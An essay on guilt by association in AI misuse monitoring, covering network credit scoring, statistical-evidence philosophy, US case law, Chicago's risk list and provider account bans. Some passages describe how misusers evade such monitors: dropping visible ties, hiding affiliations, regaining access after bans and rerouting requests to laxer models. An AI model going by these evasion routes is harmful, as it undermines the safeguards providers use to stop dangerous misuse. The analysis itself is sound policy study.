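According to the formula, selectivity makes scores more accurate only if √s is less than c. Wei and colleagues prove that scores always become less accurate if c is 1 or less. This reaction does the most damage where people's own records are poor, which is also where lenders have most reason to look at friends. In the second row, friends still help, because 2.7 is much better than the 0.5 from the borrower's own record. But the lender gets less than it would expect from data collected before people knew about the scoring.

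The effect on access to credit is also mixed. People with good scores keep to themselves, and a reliable borrower with poor friends can lose access to credit even though their own record hasn't changed. In a version of the model with only two types of people, those with low creditworthiness avoid even each other, because each such friend makes a lender surer that they are a bad risk. But the threat of exclusion can also push people to improve their finances, which raises their friends' scores too.

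Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Scoring by Incorporating Dynamic Networked Information*, examine what happens when the process repeats. A lender publishes scores, people choose contacts partly by those scores, and the lender uses the new contacts to update the scores. For people within a certain range of scores, the estimates become more accurate than any estimate based on the person's own record alone could be. This result also depends on the assumption that people choose partners of similar creditworthiness, and the researchers tested it only on simulated data.

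Wei's model suggests that if users learn that their access to AI depends on their contacts, those with the most to lose will become choosier about whom they associate with. A well-established laboratory might refuse to add a visiting researcher to its account because the visitor has no history with the provider or once had an account closed by mistake. The visitor would then have fewer respectable ties and look more suspicious to the next monitor. The same pressure might also have a benefit, since the laboratory might take more care that its members follow the rules.

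AI providers mostly see recorded ties, though, and these can be much easier to give up than a friendship. Two colleagues can stop sharing an account and still work together. Misusers have the strongest reason to avoid creating these ties, while many innocent people don't know they share an address with anyone. A tie that was 40 times as common among misusers before they knew about the rule may be much weaker evidence of misuse afterwards. A provider would need to measure the likelihood ratio again, and could not assume that the remaining ties are the most meaningful.

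### What lenders have done with social data

Lenddo, which operated in Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines, is the best-known company to have scored borrowers by their online contacts. Wei and colleagues, relying on press reports from 2013 and 2014, describe a system that used applicants' education, employment, number of followers, and information about their friends. Applicants agreed to let the company scan accounts such as Facebook, Gmail and LinkedIn, and sometimes their phone activity, but the score also used their friends' information.

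Popular Science's *Facebook Could Check Your Loan Applications Against Your Friends’ Credit* describes a similar idea, a Facebook patent that would let a lender look at the credit scores of an applicant's Facebook friends when deciding on a loan. The patent also covers blocking messages from senders with no chain of connections to the recipient. The article compares the lending idea to redlining, the practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods, and points out that a lender could deny someone a car loan because of a distant cousin or an old classmate. The patent does not show that Facebook or any lender used the method.

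Friend lists may not be the best social data for judging borrowers. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues cite a study by De Cnudde and colleagues that used Facebook data from applicants for small loans. Friends who interacted with the applicant were better predictors than friends who did not, but people who merely behaved like the applicant were better predictors than either group.

Scoring by phone use spread much further. M-Shwari, a Kenyan service launched in 2012, used a simple rule based on people's mobile money use. Björkegren and Grissen report that by early 2019 more than 68 other digital credit products had followed, and 27% of Kenya's population had taken out a digital loan. They describe the scoring methods as similar to their own, which relies on the borrower's conduct. But some lenders' apps ask to see the user's call history, so they could also collect information about contacts.

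### People with no record of their own

The best argument for using ties is that they can help people who have no other way to prove themselves. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate that more than two billion adults lack a basic bank account. Young people and immigrants can also be reliable borrowers without a record to show it. A rule that considers only a person's own record leaves these people with no evidence in their favour, though it may sound fair. In Wei's model, when c is 1, two friends' records are as informative to the lender as one record of the borrower's own.

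The call-network results give this argument some support. Calling habits and contacts' arrears together had an AUROC of 0.915, slightly higher than the 0.899 for bank records and personal details. But everyone in that test already had a bank account and had just received a credit card, so the result may not hold for people banks turn away. Björkegren and Grissen tested people without credit files and got useful predictions without the contacts' records. Their method still requires a phone history, so information about ties may be most useful for assessing someone who has neither a credit file nor a phone history.

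Óskarsdóttir and colleagues propose that lenders use contacts only in a borrower's favour, so that good contacts raise a score and bad contacts leave it neutral. Whether this helps everyone depends on what the lender would have done without information about contacts. Suppose 1,000 applicants have no credit record and 10% of them would default. Half have contacts who repay their debts, and 5% of this half would default, compared with 15% of the others.

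A lender that accepts a risk of at most 8% would refuse all 1,000 people if it knew nothing about their contacts. If it knew about the contacts, it could lend to 500 of them, and the rest would be no worse off. A lender that accepts a risk of up to 12% would lend to all 1,000 without that information. Looking at contacts would give it a reason to refuse the second group, 425 of whom would have repaid. To follow the favourable-only rule, it would have to keep lending to people whose risk it now knows to be 15%.

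An AI provider that refuses detailed virology to every new account is like the cautious lender, and a trusted colleague who vouches for the virologist can only help. If the provider normally answers such questions, vouching could gradually become a reason to refuse people whom nobody vouches for. Prosper's experience also suggests that vouching is more informative when the colleague knows the virologist and has something to lose, such as some of their own access, and when the provider does not reward people for each new user they bring in.

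## What is wrong with guilt by association

A lender that refuses a borrower because the borrower's friends have defaulted may be right about the risk, but many people would still think the refusal unfair. A decision is guilt by association when it counts what a person's connections did against that person without adequate evidence that they took part. If an AI provider can show that two people split a dangerous project between them, it has evidence about both, and refusing them is not guilt by association.

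How much evidence is enough depends partly on how severe the response is and partly on why penalising people for their ties is thought to be wrong. There are at least four objections to it. Each combines a factual premise with a moral one to support the conclusion that a provider should not penalise someone merely for a tie to a misuser.

| Complaint | Factual premise | Moral premise |
|---|---|---|
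| The inference is weak | Most people with a tie to a misuser are innocent | It is wrong to penalise someone who is probably innocent |
| It ignores the individual | A tie reveals what a type of person tends to do, not what this person did | Decision-makers should judge people on facts about themselves |
| People cannot control it | People cannot control what their contacts do | It is wrong to burden people for what they cannot control |
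| It discourages lawful contact | People will drop lawful contacts that might cost them access | It is wrong to put lawful relationships under this pressure |

### Weak evidence

Usually, most people with a tie to someone who misuses AI are innocent. Even in the invented example of a tie 40 times as common among misusers, about 96% of the linked users had done nothing wrong. But if, for example, two accounts upload successive parts of the same unpublished weapons protocol, their users are probably working together.

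The moral premise is too broad. Airports search the luggage of millions of people who are almost certainly innocent, and few travellers think this is unjust. The premise is much more convincing for serious penalties such as bans.

Better evidence would fully answer this complaint. If a provider finds a connection shared by 99 misusers for every innocent user, someone who objects only to weak inferences has no objection left. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about whether such odds are enough.

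### When guilt is 99% likely

Suppose that 1,000 people attend an event at a stadium and only ten bought tickets. A prosecutor charges one spectator, John, with gatecrashing. The only evidence is the ticket count, which makes it 99% likely that he is guilty. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made the gatecrasher case famous in the 1970s, and this version comes from *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012). In a similar case, 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard attack a guard while the other stands aside. Nobody can tell who stood aside, so a prosecutor charges one of the 25 at random, who is 96% likely to be guilty.

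Most people think a conviction would be wrong in both cases, although they would accept one based on a video or eyewitness testimony that was no more reliable. Ross notes in a survey of the debate that psychologists have confirmed this reluctance in experiments. Both cases are unusually pure examples of guilt by association, because nearly all the evidence against the accused concerns what the people around him did.

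Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, offers an explanation. In her main example, a cab weaves across the road at night and forces Mrs Smith to crash. She couldn't see its colour, but six of the ten cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab. A civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely than not, and 60% meets that standard. Yet it seems wrong to make Red Cab pay.

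Thomson suggests that the case lacks evidence with a suitable causal connection to the accident. If a witness thought the cab looked red, its being red would explain that impression. If Red Cab had thrown a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would explain the bad driving. Red Cab's share of the cabs in town neither caused the accident nor resulted from it. A jury that relied on that share could reach the right verdict only by luck.

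This distinction can separate ties that are equally suspicious statistically. If a user sought out a banned user because both wanted to make a weapon, the user's intention explains the tie, so it is arguably the kind of evidence Thomson wants. If the banned user taught the other to evade safeguards, the tie could explain the misuse. But if the two share an IP address only because they use the same phone company, the tie has no causal connection to anyone's conduct. A provider that knows only that a tie is 40 times as common among misusers cannot tell which of these explanations applies to a particular person.

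Enoch and colleagues propose a different test, Sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if its holder would probably not have held it had it been false. If John had bought a ticket, the ticket count would have been almost the same and the court would still have convicted him. A video passes the test because it probably would not have shown John climbing the fence if he had bought a ticket. A shared network address fails, as the ticket count does, because the virologist would share it whether innocent or not.

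It is less clear why a court should care whether its evidence can support knowledge. Enoch and colleagues ask readers whether they would rather have their children live under a legal system that convicts only on such evidence, or one that also uses statistics and convicts fewer innocent people. They think it would be a kind of fetishism to choose the less accurate system for the sake of better-founded beliefs.

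One defence of the law's suspicion of statistics is based on incentives and adapts Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence about a defendant's character. Suppose John is going to an event and knows that a court would convict him of gatecrashing because most people there had no ticket. He would be convicted whether or not he bought one, so he may as well save his money. The threat of punishment can deter him only if it depends on what he does. Similarly, an AI user who expects to be banned because of a flatmate's conduct has less reason to follow the provider's rules.

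Enoch and colleagues concede that real incentives are more complicated. John might keep his ticket as proof, for instance. Some would-be offenders also know that if they do nothing, there will be no crime for anyone to blame on them using statistics. Where the incentive problem does not arise, their argument gives no reason to treat statistics differently from other evidence.

Other scholars reject parts of this account. Michael Pardo has argued that Safety should matter in law, where Safety means roughly that a belief could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre defend their original view against this argument in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019). *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that reasons unrelated to accuracy do not straightforwardly show that statistics are insufficient to establish legal responsibility.

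It is still unclear whether a high probability of guilt is enough for moral blame. Enoch and colleagues suggest that blaming or resenting someone may require knowledge, but they are not sure. If it does, the ticket count could justify more ticket inspectors at the next event but not calling John a cheat. A provider can respect this distinction by telling users "We give these answers only to verified laboratories", which accuses nobody. It needs evidence of what the user did before it says "you have violated our policies", because that is an accusation.

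### What it means to treat someone as an individual

Enoch and colleagues warn that we only rename the problem if we say that Thomson's witness gives evidence about the individual cab and the market share does not. An eyewitness who is right 70% of the time is also a member of a statistical class, and both kinds of evidence reveal something about the cab.

A more general reply, whose best-known defender is the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, is that all evidence relies on generalisations. A monitor that restricts a user because they asked last month how to evade safeguards predicts their behaviour from what other users did after asking similar questions. If generalising were wrong in itself, it would also be wrong for the provider to rely on a user's own history.

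Thomson answers that the two sides are talking about different things. She accepts that confidence in a causal explanation may ultimately rest on statistics. For example, a witness's testimony that the cab was red is weaker evidence if the witness often mistakes green for red. Statistics can even be individualised evidence in her sense. If a company's workforce differs greatly in race from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the company's rejection of a particular applicant. Thomson cares about the causal connection, whether or not the evidence is statistical.

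Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher, also accepts that generalisations are unavoidable. He argues that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to how they have shaped their lives through their choices, and respecting their ability to choose differently from others like them. This account makes the moral objection to guilt by association more defensible. A monitor may consider a user's connections, but it would wrong a virologist if it gave more weight to a shared address than to three years of ordinary vaccine research.

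Eidelson's view also explains why some ties are fairer evidence than others. Users choose to buy access from a known account farm or to join a group that trades ways around safeguards, but they don't choose to have a brother. When an account is new, the provider has little evidence of the user's choices, so the complaint has less force unless the provider could easily get more evidence.

Even if a provider weights each piece of evidence to make its monitor as accurate as possible, the monitor's mistakes can still fall mostly on a small group of innocent users. Suppose a monitor that ignores users' ties blocks 100 of 100,000 innocent users by mistake, more or less at random. A monitor that considers ties mistakenly blocks only 80, but all of them are among the 1,000 innocent users with a tie to a misuser.

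A parent who knew nothing about a child's future contacts would prefer the monitor that uses ties, because it makes fewer mistakes. Innocent users with ties have good reason to disagree, because this monitor blocks 8% of them, compared with 0.1% for a monitor that ignores ties. The monitor that uses ties blocks none of the innocent users without ties.

### Circumstances beyond a person's control

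Those 80 users might also object that they could have done nothing to avoid the mistake. This is clearest for people who share a phone company's address with a misuser. People have more control over whom they write papers with or lend a password to, but even someone who chooses carefully cannot control what those people do later or find out everything they have already done.

The moral premise is too strong, though. Health authorities quarantine people who caught a disease through no fault of their own, and insurers charge young drivers more although nobody chooses their age. Most people accept some burdens of this kind. A more plausible premise is that a burden people could not avoid needs a better justification than one they chose to risk, and should be as small as its purpose allows.

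For an AI provider, this favours measures that innocent users can escape through their own actions. An identity check lets the virologist distinguish themselves from the banned user. A permanent restriction on everyone behind a shared address gives them no way to do so. Because nobody can avoid that restriction by behaving well, it also has the incentive problem that Enoch and colleagues describe.

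### Pressure to avoid lawful contacts

Guilt by association can discourage lawful relationships because some people can escape suspicion by giving up their contacts. Wei and colleagues' model predicted that borrowers would become choosier about their friends, but AI users may react less because they cannot avoid ties they cannot see, and most will never learn how a provider's monitor works.

Users are most likely to react this way when a tie is visible and they have a lot to lose. For instance, a charity that helps former offenders may stop letting them use its computers, depriving them of a source of support.

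Unlike the complaint about weak evidence, this one can apply even when the monitor is right about the risk. It can also apply to small penalties, if there are enough of them. But a rule doesn't seem wrong just because it puts pressure on some lawful relationship. A rule against sharing accounts, for example, will inconvenience honest colleagues but may still be worth having. The provider needs to ask which relationships would suffer, how valuable they are, and how much misuse the rule would prevent.

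### Precaution or punishment

A provider could reply that it is not punishing anyone. A model that declines to tell the virologist how a virus suppresses the immune system is withholding information that might be dangerous, which need not imply that the virologist has done wrong. Enoch and colleagues note that using statistics for some precautions and decisions about allocating resources raises no initial suspicion. A person who avoids a delicatessen's sandwiches because other customers fell ill does not wrong the delicatessen.

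Comparing an AI provider to a shop that turns away a customer works best for a single refusal. A person who cannot buy a sandwich in one shop can go to the next, but a researcher who loses access to a leading AI model may find nothing as good. If providers share lists of suspicious users, they may all refuse the researcher. An indefinite ban with a notice that the user broke the rules is very close to a punishment, even if the provider calls it something else.

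Three features help to tell them apart. A precaution should end when the risk does, so the provider should lift it if the virologist turns out not to know the banned user. It should cover only the dangerous capability, so a provider worried about virology has no precautionary reason to take away help with tax returns. And it should apply equally to people who pose the same risk for other reasons. If a provider blocks users whose contacts suggest a 4% risk but allows users whose requests are worded in a way that suggests the same risk, it is probably acting on something other than caution.

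Even a genuine precaution has to do more good than harm, and calling it a precaution answers only part of the complaint about control, because it doesn't address the relationships that people give up. Precautions can also turn into something harsher once other people start to use them, as happened with a police programme in Chicago.

### Chicago's list

In March 2013, Chicago's police gave their district commanders the Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people they considered at the highest risk of gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in *Predictions put into practice*. The first version of the model used only arrest networks. A person's score went up if someone arrested with them, or someone arrested with one of those people, later became a homicide victim. The model added up these links over five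 years and gave more weight to recent ones. The police then used their own intelligence to adjust the list.

The model predicted who would be killed, not who would kill. The table shows what happened over the following year.

| Group | Homicide victims | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 3 | 0.7% |
| Other former arrestees with at least one link to a homicide victim | 64 | 0.4% |
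| Former arrestees without a link | 253 | 0.03% |
| Residents without a criminal record | 85 | 0.003% |

Former arrestees with an arrest link were about 12 times as likely to be killed as those without one. But more than 99% of the people on the list survived the year, and the list included fewer than 1% of the city's 405 homicide victims. The objection that association is weak evidence therefore applies even though these ties were good predictors by the usual standards.

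The programme was supposed to prevent violence, but commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and most told officers to contact the people listed. Saunders and colleagues compared these people with similar former arrestees who were not on the list, and found that they were no less likely to be shot or killed. Officers were about 50% more likely to record at least one contact with the people listed, who were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

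The last result rests on nine arrests, compared with five in the matched group, and was the only significant difference among five measures of gun violence, so it may be partly chance. The police's explanation was that officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects when there was a shooting. If so, a score that started from the deaths of people's associates had become a reason to suspect them of violence. Saunders and colleagues point out that the list may have helped the police catch more of the people responsible. The arrests alone cannot show whether it did, and the evaluation found no evidence that the pilot reduced violence.

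In response, the Chicago Police Department (2016) accepted that the programme had shown no benefit in its early months, but said that RAND had not evaluated the predictive model and that a much-improved fifth version was already in use. The model's developers reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is far more than 0.7%, but over a longer period and for a much broader outcome than being killed.

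By its fifth version, the model no longer used arrest links, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). That version used people's own arrests, their experiences as victims, and whether the police believed they belonged to a gang. It scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, almost 400,000 people, including those arrested for minor offences, but not gunshot victims whom the police had never arrested.

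Users of the scores often misunderstood them. The police identified 16.3% of the people with scores as gang members, but one district commander put the share of gang members and associates at about 95%, and an intelligence officer thought everyone with a score belonged to a gang. Training material still described arrest links as part of the model after the developers had removed them. The scores were not updated for nearly two and a half years.

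The police also let all sworn staff see the scores and shared them with the sheriff, prosecutors and the mayor's office. A score could lead to an official warning visit, and a person who had been visited might face harsher charges if arrested again. Because the model counted arrests that never led to a conviction, the Office of Inspector General warned that the programme may in effect have punished people for crimes nobody had proved. The police ended the programme in November 2019.

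An AI provider could repeat some of these mistakes with a label such as "connected to high-risk account". The team that creates the label may intend it only to queue accounts for review. But staff who later see the label without the reasons for it may read it as a finding about the user.

### Four hard cases

Some connections test the definition of guilt by association more severely than a shared phone company does.

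A fraudster's flatmate might use their shared home internet connection to ask the model for help with a CV. Banning the flatmate would be plain guilt by association. But if the flatmate asks, shortly after the fraudster's victims have paid, how to move money abroad in small amounts, the provider has evidence of the flatmate's own involvement. This evidence is not conclusive, because fraudsters also trick people into moving money for them, but it would justify a review and perhaps a refusal to help with the transfers.

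If two teenage siblings share a tablet and the provider blocks it because one of them used it to write threats, the other loses access too. The provider has inferred nothing about the second teenager's character, so the objection that association is weak evidence hardly applies. The block still fits the definition of guilt by association, because the second teenager is worse off for something the first one did. "Guilt" is misleading here, because the provider can't tell the two apart. Separate logins or an identity check would usually solve the problem.

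Suppose an AI provider suspects that a doctoral student's supervisor is developing a weapon. If there is a 50% chance that the supervisor is doing so and, in that case, a 20% chance that the student is knowingly helping, there is only a 10% chance that the student is a knowing participant. But the student's experiments could advance the weapon even if the student doesn't know about it.

In this case, "the person's own part" could mean either an unwitting contribution or a knowing one. An unwitting contribution can justify refusing requests that serve the suspected project, because the refusal keeps the answers from the supervisor, but blaming the student requires evidence that the student knew. The restriction should therefore apply to the project, and the student should no longer face it after moving to another laboratory.

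Misusers may be much more likely than other users to have contact with known hackers, but among journalists who cover computer crime, such contact proves almost nothing because talking to hackers is part of the job. A monitor that compares one of these journalists with the average user will badly overestimate the risk. A request to explain a malware sample fits the journalist's work, while a request to run it against a company's network would be suspicious from anyone. The objection to treating lawful contact as suspicious is particularly strong here, since the public learns about crimes and security failures from reporters who have such sources.

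A hacker could also pretend to be a journalist, so the provider may need some confirmation of the person's work. It should not demand the names of sources.

### Personal involvement in US constitutional law

US courts have faced similar questions about party members, protesters and people who happened to be near a crime. The constitutional rules they developed bind governments, so a private AI company that bans a user for knowing a hacker does not violate the US Constitution, although other laws may apply. The cases are still useful because judges had to decide how much personal involvement justifies severe consequences.

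In *Scales v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law against membership of organisations that advocated the violent overthrow of the government. Junius Scales, an active member of the Communist Party, argued that the law made him guilty by association. The Court agreed that "guilt is personal", and that a person's relationship to other people's crimes must be substantial enough to justify punishment.

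The Court nevertheless upheld his conviction. It read the law as covering only active members who knew about the illegal advocacy and specifically intended to bring about a violent overthrow. Prosecutors had to prove activity and knowledge separately. Taking part in the party's general affairs could show that someone was active, but proving knowledge required a link to the illegal part of its work. The Court compared such members to conspirators and accomplices, who can also be guilty without committing the main crime themselves. Scales received a six-year sentence and served 15 months before President Kennedy commuted it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Scales v. United States*.

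In the companion case, *Noto v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed another party member's conviction. It held that a court must judge defendants on the evidence in their own trials, not on its assumptions about the party's doctrines.

NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware (1982) extended the requirement of personal intent to civil damages. White merchants in Mississippi had sued people who organised or joined a civil rights boycott, during which some violence occurred. The Supreme Court held that the merchants could recover losses caused by violence from those responsible for it, but not from others merely because they belonged to the same group. To hold a member liable for belonging, a court would need proof that the group itself had unlawful goals and that the member specifically intended to further them.

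These cases concern final decisions to punish or award damages. An AI monitor more often decides whether to look more closely, so the nearest legal comparison is a police search. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin. They also patted down the dozen or so customers. Ventura Ybarra was standing by a pinball machine, and an officer found six packets of heroin in his pocket.

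The Court held that the search of Ybarra was unconstitutional. His "mere propinquity" to a suspect did not give the police probable cause, because they needed a reason specific to him. Finding heroin on him did not make the search constitutional. Thomson similarly argues that a correct verdict does not excuse a jury that reached it by luck.

Illinois also argued that the first pat-down was a precaution against hidden weapons. The Court rejected this too, because the officers had no reason to think that Ybarra was armed. His hands were empty, he had made no threatening gesture, and his heavy jacket was normal clothing for Illinois in early March. The police needed less suspicion for a precautionary search, but they still had to suspect Ybarra himself.

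An AI provider need not be this strict about every review. Checking an account's recent history is usually less intrusive than searching someone's pockets, although reading months of private conversations may be more intrusive. The provider also cannot tell that a user shows no sign of wrongdoing until it looks at what the user has done.

A closer connection can be enough for an arrest. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police had found cocaine in a car with three men in it, none of whom admitted owning it. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the arrest of a passenger, Joseph Pringle. It repeated that probable cause must concern the particular person, but said it cannot be defined as a percentage. The case differs from *Ybarra* mainly because people riding together in a small car are more likely to be involved in a common enterprise than customers in a public bar.

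## Membership of an organisation as evidence and as a ground for penalties

Colleagues usually have more to do with each other than customers in a bar, but in a large company or university most of them don't know what the others are working on. An AI provider can use a person's membership of an organisation as evidence of what a request is for, as a credential that opens restricted features, or as a ground for penalising all the members for something one of them did. Each use needs its own justification. For example, a military institute's name might justify looking closely at one grant application without justifying a ban on everyone who works there.

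### What an institution's name adds to a biology request

The case for considering a requester's institution is that the content of a dual-use request rarely reveals its purpose. People who state a harmful aim are easy to stop, but Anthropic considers such openness a sign that they are not very sophisticated. An expert can present dangerous work as vaccine research.

The expert may even be sincere. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the overall goal. An honest scientist's requests in such a programme would reveal nothing wrong, and the best evidence about the project would be who was running it.

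Two cases involving toxins show that the content of a request can reveal little about its purpose. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and antidepressants. The atlas also covered molecules that cause paralysis. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in quarterly progress reports. The biology classifier let most of this work proceed, as Anthropic had intended, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic's concerns rested partly on context, including state support for both projects and international assessments that described this kind of toxin work in the first researcher's location as concerning.

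A military institute's name helped to prompt an investigation in the chikungunya case, but the classifier had already blocked every exchange, so the name affected only whether Anthropic looked further. Investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists at civilian and military institutions covert access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts, the operator regained access within days. The platform's developer later changed it to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude also helped to edit research outputs from the chikungunya project, so Anthropic infers that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

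The investigation was worthwhile, but it found a way around access rules, not a plan to hurt anyone. That finding is weak evidence that a military institute's name predicts harmful intent. Armies also want vaccines for their soldiers, and Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable, so they can't show how often investigating such a name finds no wrongdoing.

The 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions is more informative, and it mostly supports the sceptics. Most of the roughly 35 research efforts were ordinary, but Anthropic describes some as having notable dual-use potential. If seven did, a rule restricting all research at these institutions would affect four ordinary projects for every dual-use one, and the dual-use research may itself be entirely legitimate. Anthropic does not give the share of dual-use projects at similar institutions in other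 countries. If a fifth of the projects at any large biomedical institute have notable dual-use potential, the affiliation does not help to find dual-use work, let alone misuse.

A defender of institutional signals could reply that they also show what a person is able to do. The orthopoxvirus application described high-containment facilities and planned work with live viruses. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and file labels suggested that the research group had physical access to samples. An answer is more dangerous when the person asking has access to such a laboratory. But a vaccine developer needs the same equipment, so having it is a reason for more care and not a sign of bad intent.

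An institution's name also becomes a less useful warning sign over time. Scientists who learn that a military institute's name attracted an investigation can leave it out of their next request. The bird flu researcher already used a privacy-focused email service with an automatically generated username. Eventually the monitor may catch mainly people who are open about where they work. Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it did not have to decide whether an affiliation alone could justify a ban.

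### Membership as a credential

When a credential gives people access, they have a reason to prove where they work instead of hiding it. In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, for a limited group of business customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserves access for organisations that do legitimate research, work to improve human health, and have strong security and governance. OpenAI's *Request access* says the company may have to turn some applicants away for now.

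OpenAI also has a separate tier for biologists who use its mainline models. The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation, and their authority to apply for the organisation. The research has to fit the institution's mission. The form also asks the organisation to confirm that it has:

- channels for reporting misconduct
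- controls against misuse by insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access
- a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme

The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. It must also cover other people's claims against OpenAI if someone uses its access in breach of the terms, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. An institution that vouches for its scientists on these terms has something to lose, like the friends on Prosper who put money into a loan.

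Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable and, with looser safeguards, to users it has vetted as Mythos. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can use the latest Mythos model through both programmes. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, so it can still check what members do after admitting them.

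People without a credential usually get a weaker model rather than a refusal. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but it sends requests to write exploits to Anthropic's less capable Opus models. In biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced such fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The update mostly helps with everyday health and educational questions. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5 afterwards, so the virologist in the opening case would have noticed little improvement.

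An independent researcher has no obvious way to qualify under OpenAI's terms. A retired virologist or a biologist between jobs has no institutional mission for the research to fit and nobody to oversee it. A company with three employees may struggle to supervise its own staff in the way OpenAI's application form describes. The terms do not exclude little-known universities, but these may have to work harder to convince a reviewer who has never heard of them. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which covers selected institutions that already have service agreements, acknowledges that the standard safeguards can hinder researchers with beneficial aims. Neither OpenAI's form nor Anthropic's announcements state how many applicants the companies reject.

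Access has also depended on location and nationality. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, although the company said it was working with the government to admit others, including partners abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that a White House directive in June barred all foreign nationals from the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the US, and that Anthropic responded by pausing both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the directive followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The directive therefore excluded users by nationality although the problem was in the model. Three months after the two models were released, a scientist outside the US could reasonably have worried about a repeat.

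Exclusions can also add up, so that someone without a recognised institution may face both a higher price and a weaker model. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers a special team plan only to laboratories led by a principal investigator, or someone equivalent, at an academic or nonprofit institution. This is a commercial offer unrelated to safety, and any researcher can apply for separate project credits.

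Despite these costs, there is a good reason to rely on institutions: a provider can rarely establish what a scientist privately intends, but it can check whether anyone would notice if the scientist started to do something dangerous. A credential proves, at most, that someone would notice. The state-associated laboratory in the orthopoxvirus case might well have met demanding biosafety standards, and a well-run institution can employ someone who wants to cause harm.

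If supervision is what matters, independent researchers could get it without an employer. A university could host them, or a professional body could check their projects and accept the same duty to report misuse. Until they have such supervision, a provider may be justified in withholding the most dangerous details from them, but it has no grounds for treating the lack of an employer as a sign of bad character or for raising their risk score when they ask about something else.

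### Two companies that lost access to Claude

On Friday 17 April 2026 Anthropic suspended the Claude accounts of Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. More than 60 people lost their conversation histories and the tools they had connected to the model. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the email they received. In it, Anthropic wrote that automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals associated with your account" that violated the usage policy, and that staff had reviewed the signals. The email named no specific rule and directed the company to a web form to appeal.

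Belo's Pato Molina complained publicly, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored access after 15 hours. Molina wrote that the suspension was "apparently" a false positive, but an AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*, treats the restored access as confirmation that the system had malfunctioned. A provider might also restore an account after removing one offending user, or because of bad publicity. The reversal makes an error likely, but it doesn't establish what the error was.

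A second case depends on one anonymous report. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a user named alpinisme says that about 70 people at an agricultural technology company found one Monday that their accounts had been suspended. Each received a personal email, so the poster first looked for a cause in their own recent activity. The company's administrators had received no warning, and a day and a half later nobody had replied to their appeal. A Reddit post reported in Raw Signal's *A Reddit post claims Anthropic suspended an entire organization without warning* appears to describe the same company but puts the number of users at about 110.

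The poster wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had triggered the ban. Fertiliser is plausible, because some kinds can be used to make explosives, but this is a guess, as is the poster's assumption that Anthropic punished the whole company for one person's behaviour. The company's separate account for connecting its own software to Claude kept working, and the company was still billed for it, although the administrators could no longer log in to see the bill. If Anthropic had concluded that the company itself was dangerous, it would presumably have closed that account too.

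Several explanations fit the public facts in both cases. One employee may have broken a rule, ordinary requests from many employees may have added up to a suspicious total, or the monitor may have misclassified a group of linked accounts with similar activity as a reseller. Under the last explanation, the suspensions would be a failure to recognise a legitimate organisation, much like the false links between YouTube channels. They would be a collective penalty for an individual's conduct only under the first, and nothing in the public record shows that this happened.

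### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Official inquiries have documented a much more serious case in the Netherlands, where the state pays parents an allowance towards childcare. In 2013, after a Bulgarian gang used fake addresses to claim other benefits, the tax administration created a team to find "facilitators", organisations that made fraud possible. Its investigation of one childminding agency became known as CAF 11, after the team's Dutch initials.

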